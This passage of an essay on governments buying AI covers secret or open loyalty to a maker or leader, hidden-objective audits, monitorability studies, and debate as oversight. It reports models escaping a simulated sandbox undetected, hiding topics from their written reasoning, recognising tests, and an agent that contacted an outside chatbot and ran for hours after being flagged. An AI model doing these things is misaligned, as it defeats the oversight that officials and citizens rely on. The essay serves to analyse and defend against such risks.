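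AI systems can be made openly loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots in a hurry during a crisis. The head of state argues that the armed forces should obey their commander-in-chief, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, and this does no harm until the head of state gives an illegal order.

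A lawyer could find that gap by asking for the order of priority. Secret loyalty is harder to detect. Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, gave a hypothetical example in an interview with the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. An official asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets an answer that favours the company. The answer may be right, but the official can't tell whether OpenAI's interests shaped it. This uncertainty is more dangerous if the system controls police or soldiers, because a state can't yet confirm whose side a purchased AI would take in a constitutional crisis.

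One experiment suggests how much a buyer's access to a model matters. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed because it could only question the model and could not see its internal workings or training data. Most governments that buy a commercial model have the same limited access. The successful teams also knew they were in an auditing exercise, which a real buyer would not.

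| Route | Could the approvers evaluate it? | Did they lose their own power? | Was the loss unintended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small handovers | Each step perhaps, the total hardly at all | Slightly each time, with most of the loss falling on citizens and later officials | Yes |
| Open loyalty to a leader | Yes, by asking whose orders come first | The leader gains, but a legislature that funds the system may lose | Not on the leader's part |
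| Secret loyalty to a maker | Not with present methods | Yes | Yes for the buyer, no for the maker |

The secret kind best fits the definition of unintended self-displacement. It resembles the Tornado Cash vote, in which someone set out to deceive the people approving a proposal.

### Would officials let it happen?

Officials have strong reasons to resist giving up power. Most students in the card-game experiments kept the right to decide even when it cost them money, and the US defence department fought Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. A general who suspected that a supplier could redirect the army's drones would probably refuse to buy them. These examples give good reason to doubt that governments will carelessly accept systems whose loyalty is openly in question, but they are less reassuring about losses that nobody can see and small handovers that never look like a loss of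 power.

The same instinct can also cause trouble, because a president who guards presidential power will prefer systems that obey the president. AI might then strengthen heads of government and weaken everyone who is supposed to restrain them, rather than weakening officials in general. Legislatures often rely on people being afraid to break their rules. In the United States, for example, the Antideficiency Act makes it a crime, punishable by prison, for federal employees to knowingly spend money that Congress has not approved. The threat of prison does not deter an automated payment system, so Congress would weaken one of its own powers if it funded such a system without noticing this.

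The remedy could be to connect the software directly to the legislature and the courts. The payment system could release money only if it finds a matching approval in a register that the legislature controls. Courts could have a similar link, so that an order to stop deportations, for example, reaches the software that schedules them. Both links would need protection from the department that runs the software, since that department has the most to gain from removing them.

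In another reply, Shulman expects that AI could be easier to inspect than people are, and that rival parties might be able to verify to one another how a system works. An examiner can give an AI the same illegal order a thousand times with small variations, which nobody can do with a human officer. AI systems also leave records. David Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that when AI agents hacked other companies in recent incidents, they left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. But Rein warns that logs help only if the AI can't tamper with them, and wants developers to protect the systems that record and display its activity as carefully as other critical infrastructure.

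Even a good record doesn't stop anything by itself. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

### What evaluators found in late 2026

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, catastrophic harm was unlikely from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate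 for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

The reviewers' reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve. Their review was also fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and had less access than METR's staff have had since. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing from it. Examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would have supposed.

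The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how monitorability might change, and the institute concluded that much of it would probably erode without action. By December the institute had results from its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

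One of those properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning, where a monitor can read it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the institute's figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given topic out of their written reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

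In another test, the institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what software can reach. A monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so about 16 per cent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

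Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one exercise, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Tests can understate how well a model behaves as well as overstate it. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It also found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

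These findings make a clean test result, or a monitor that raises no alarm, weaker evidence for an approver than it was a year ago. They don't show that any government has lost power. The researchers ran simulations, often instructing the models to misbehave, and none of the tests involved a minister, a legislature or a working government department. No one found a model with a secret loyalty to its maker either. METR and the institute measured the verification gap at its widest, but they didn't test whether officials will sign away powers despite that gap.

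### Several suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. How much using several suppliers helps depends on how the government arranges their systems. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of delivering a system with a hidden loyalty.

| Arrangement | Chance that a hidden loyalty can act |
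|---|---|
| One supplier runs everything | 5 per cent |
| Three suppliers each run a third, and one disloyal third can do serious harm | 14 per cent |
| Any major action needs two of the three systems to agree | 0.7 per cent |

Dividing the work among suppliers can therefore increase the danger. Forethought itself notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. The benefit comes from making the systems check one another. These checks also slow the systems down, so a general may accept them for moving troops into the capital but not for shooting down a missile.

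The chances are not really independent either. Suppliers may use similar training data and methods, or build on the same underlying model. If every supplier used one company's AI to write its code, the same flaw could affect all three products. A purchasing department should ask what each product is built from and which AI systems helped to build it. Agreement is most informative when the makers' interests conflict. Shulman gives the example of a conservative who is sceptical of vaccines, who might believe an AI built by conservatives if it gave the same answer as the others.

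### AI that follows the law

Developers could train government AI to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should obey the law as human officials must, and that this matters most when they wield state power. In Forethought's military scenario, this rule would determine in advance what the robots do when the head of state's orders conflict with the law.

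The hard part is deciding what the law requires. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, two departments disagreed about whether averaging income was lawful. An AI that followed the department running the scheme would have raised the false debts, while an AI that decided for itself would have moved a legal decision from officials to whoever trained it. A head of government can also appoint the lawyers who interpret an emergency power.

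A short list of clear cases in which the system must refuse would avoid much of this. It could refuse to help anyone ignore a final court judgment, block a legislature from meeting, or hide the system's activity from an authorised auditor. Legislators could debate the list and put it into the purchase contract, and testers could check each item. A named human authority should review each refusal, since the AI may have misunderstood the facts. These measures would not expose a system with a secret loyalty, because it could pass the tests and act on that loyalty later.

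### Records for legislatures

A legislature could demand logs of what government AI does. For the logs to be useful, the system has to send each entry, as it is written, straight to an auditor who answers to the legislature, so that neither the AI nor the department can edit it first. The legislature also needs its own technical staff to interpret the logs.

Sampling can make review manageable. If one decision in a thousand is improper, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At five minutes per decision, one person could read the sample in almost seven weeks. Sampling works only if the reader can recognise an improper decision, which becomes less likely as the decisions become more technical.

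Sampling works well for finding recurring faults, such as a system that regularly cancels payments it should continue, but it can't find a loyalty that has never affected a decision. A system that would favor its maker only in a crisis could produce years of faultless logs. Legislatures therefore need simulated crises as well as records, although the UK results on test awareness suggest that a model may detect the simulation.

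### A weaker judge and two stronger debaters

When no human can follow the work, one option is to have AI systems argue about it in front of a less capable judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Suppose an AI works out a claimant's arrears in 1,000 steps, and the judge has time to check only one. A second AI gets a different total. Each AI gives its figure after step 500. If the figures differ, the dispute lies in the first half, and if they match, it lies in the second. After about ten rounds of halving, one disputed step remains, and the judge checks it.

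Debate works only if the question breaks down into steps that someone can check, and if the honest side can find the faulty step. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments so long and tangled that an honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to locate the mistake.

The newest results concern an AI judge that sees only one side. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation, and 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained why the judge missed more. Plausible justifications may have misled the judge, and models from one family may share blind spots, which is a reason to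 have a model from another maker argue the other side.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with differing views to judge claims about Covid-19. Those who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10 per cent more accurate than those who heard a single AI adviser. People who began with sceptical beliefs improved less than people with mainstream ones.

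Oversight becomes less reliable when the AI is much more capable than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and rated both sides on a scale like the one used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger chess player would score about 91 per cent, oversight succeeded 52 per cent of the time in the debate game. It succeeded only 10 per cent of the time in a game about finding a deliberately planted flaw in computer code. The second result is more worrying for an approver who fears that the system has a hidden loyalty.

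Two studies from 2024 help explain when debate works. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weak models to judge stronger ones on many kinds of question. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but results on other tasks were mixed. Akbir Khan and colleagues found a large benefit in that situation, using questions about stories. Human judges who had not read the story were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one. In an earlier experiment, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for each side, with no rebuttals, and found no improvement.

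Debate therefore seems most useful when one side can point to evidence that the judge can check. Officials are often in that position, because the supplier has documents they have never seen. The minister could ask a rival company's AI to look for any way the new model would leave her unable to continue a payment, and let the supplier's AI answer. If the challenger argued that the system discards caseworkers' corrections overnight, her staff could correct a test claimant's record that evening and check it in the morning. She could not test an argument about what the model would do in a crisis that nobody can stage, so there she would do better to limit what it can do without a person's agreement than to pick the more convincing debater.
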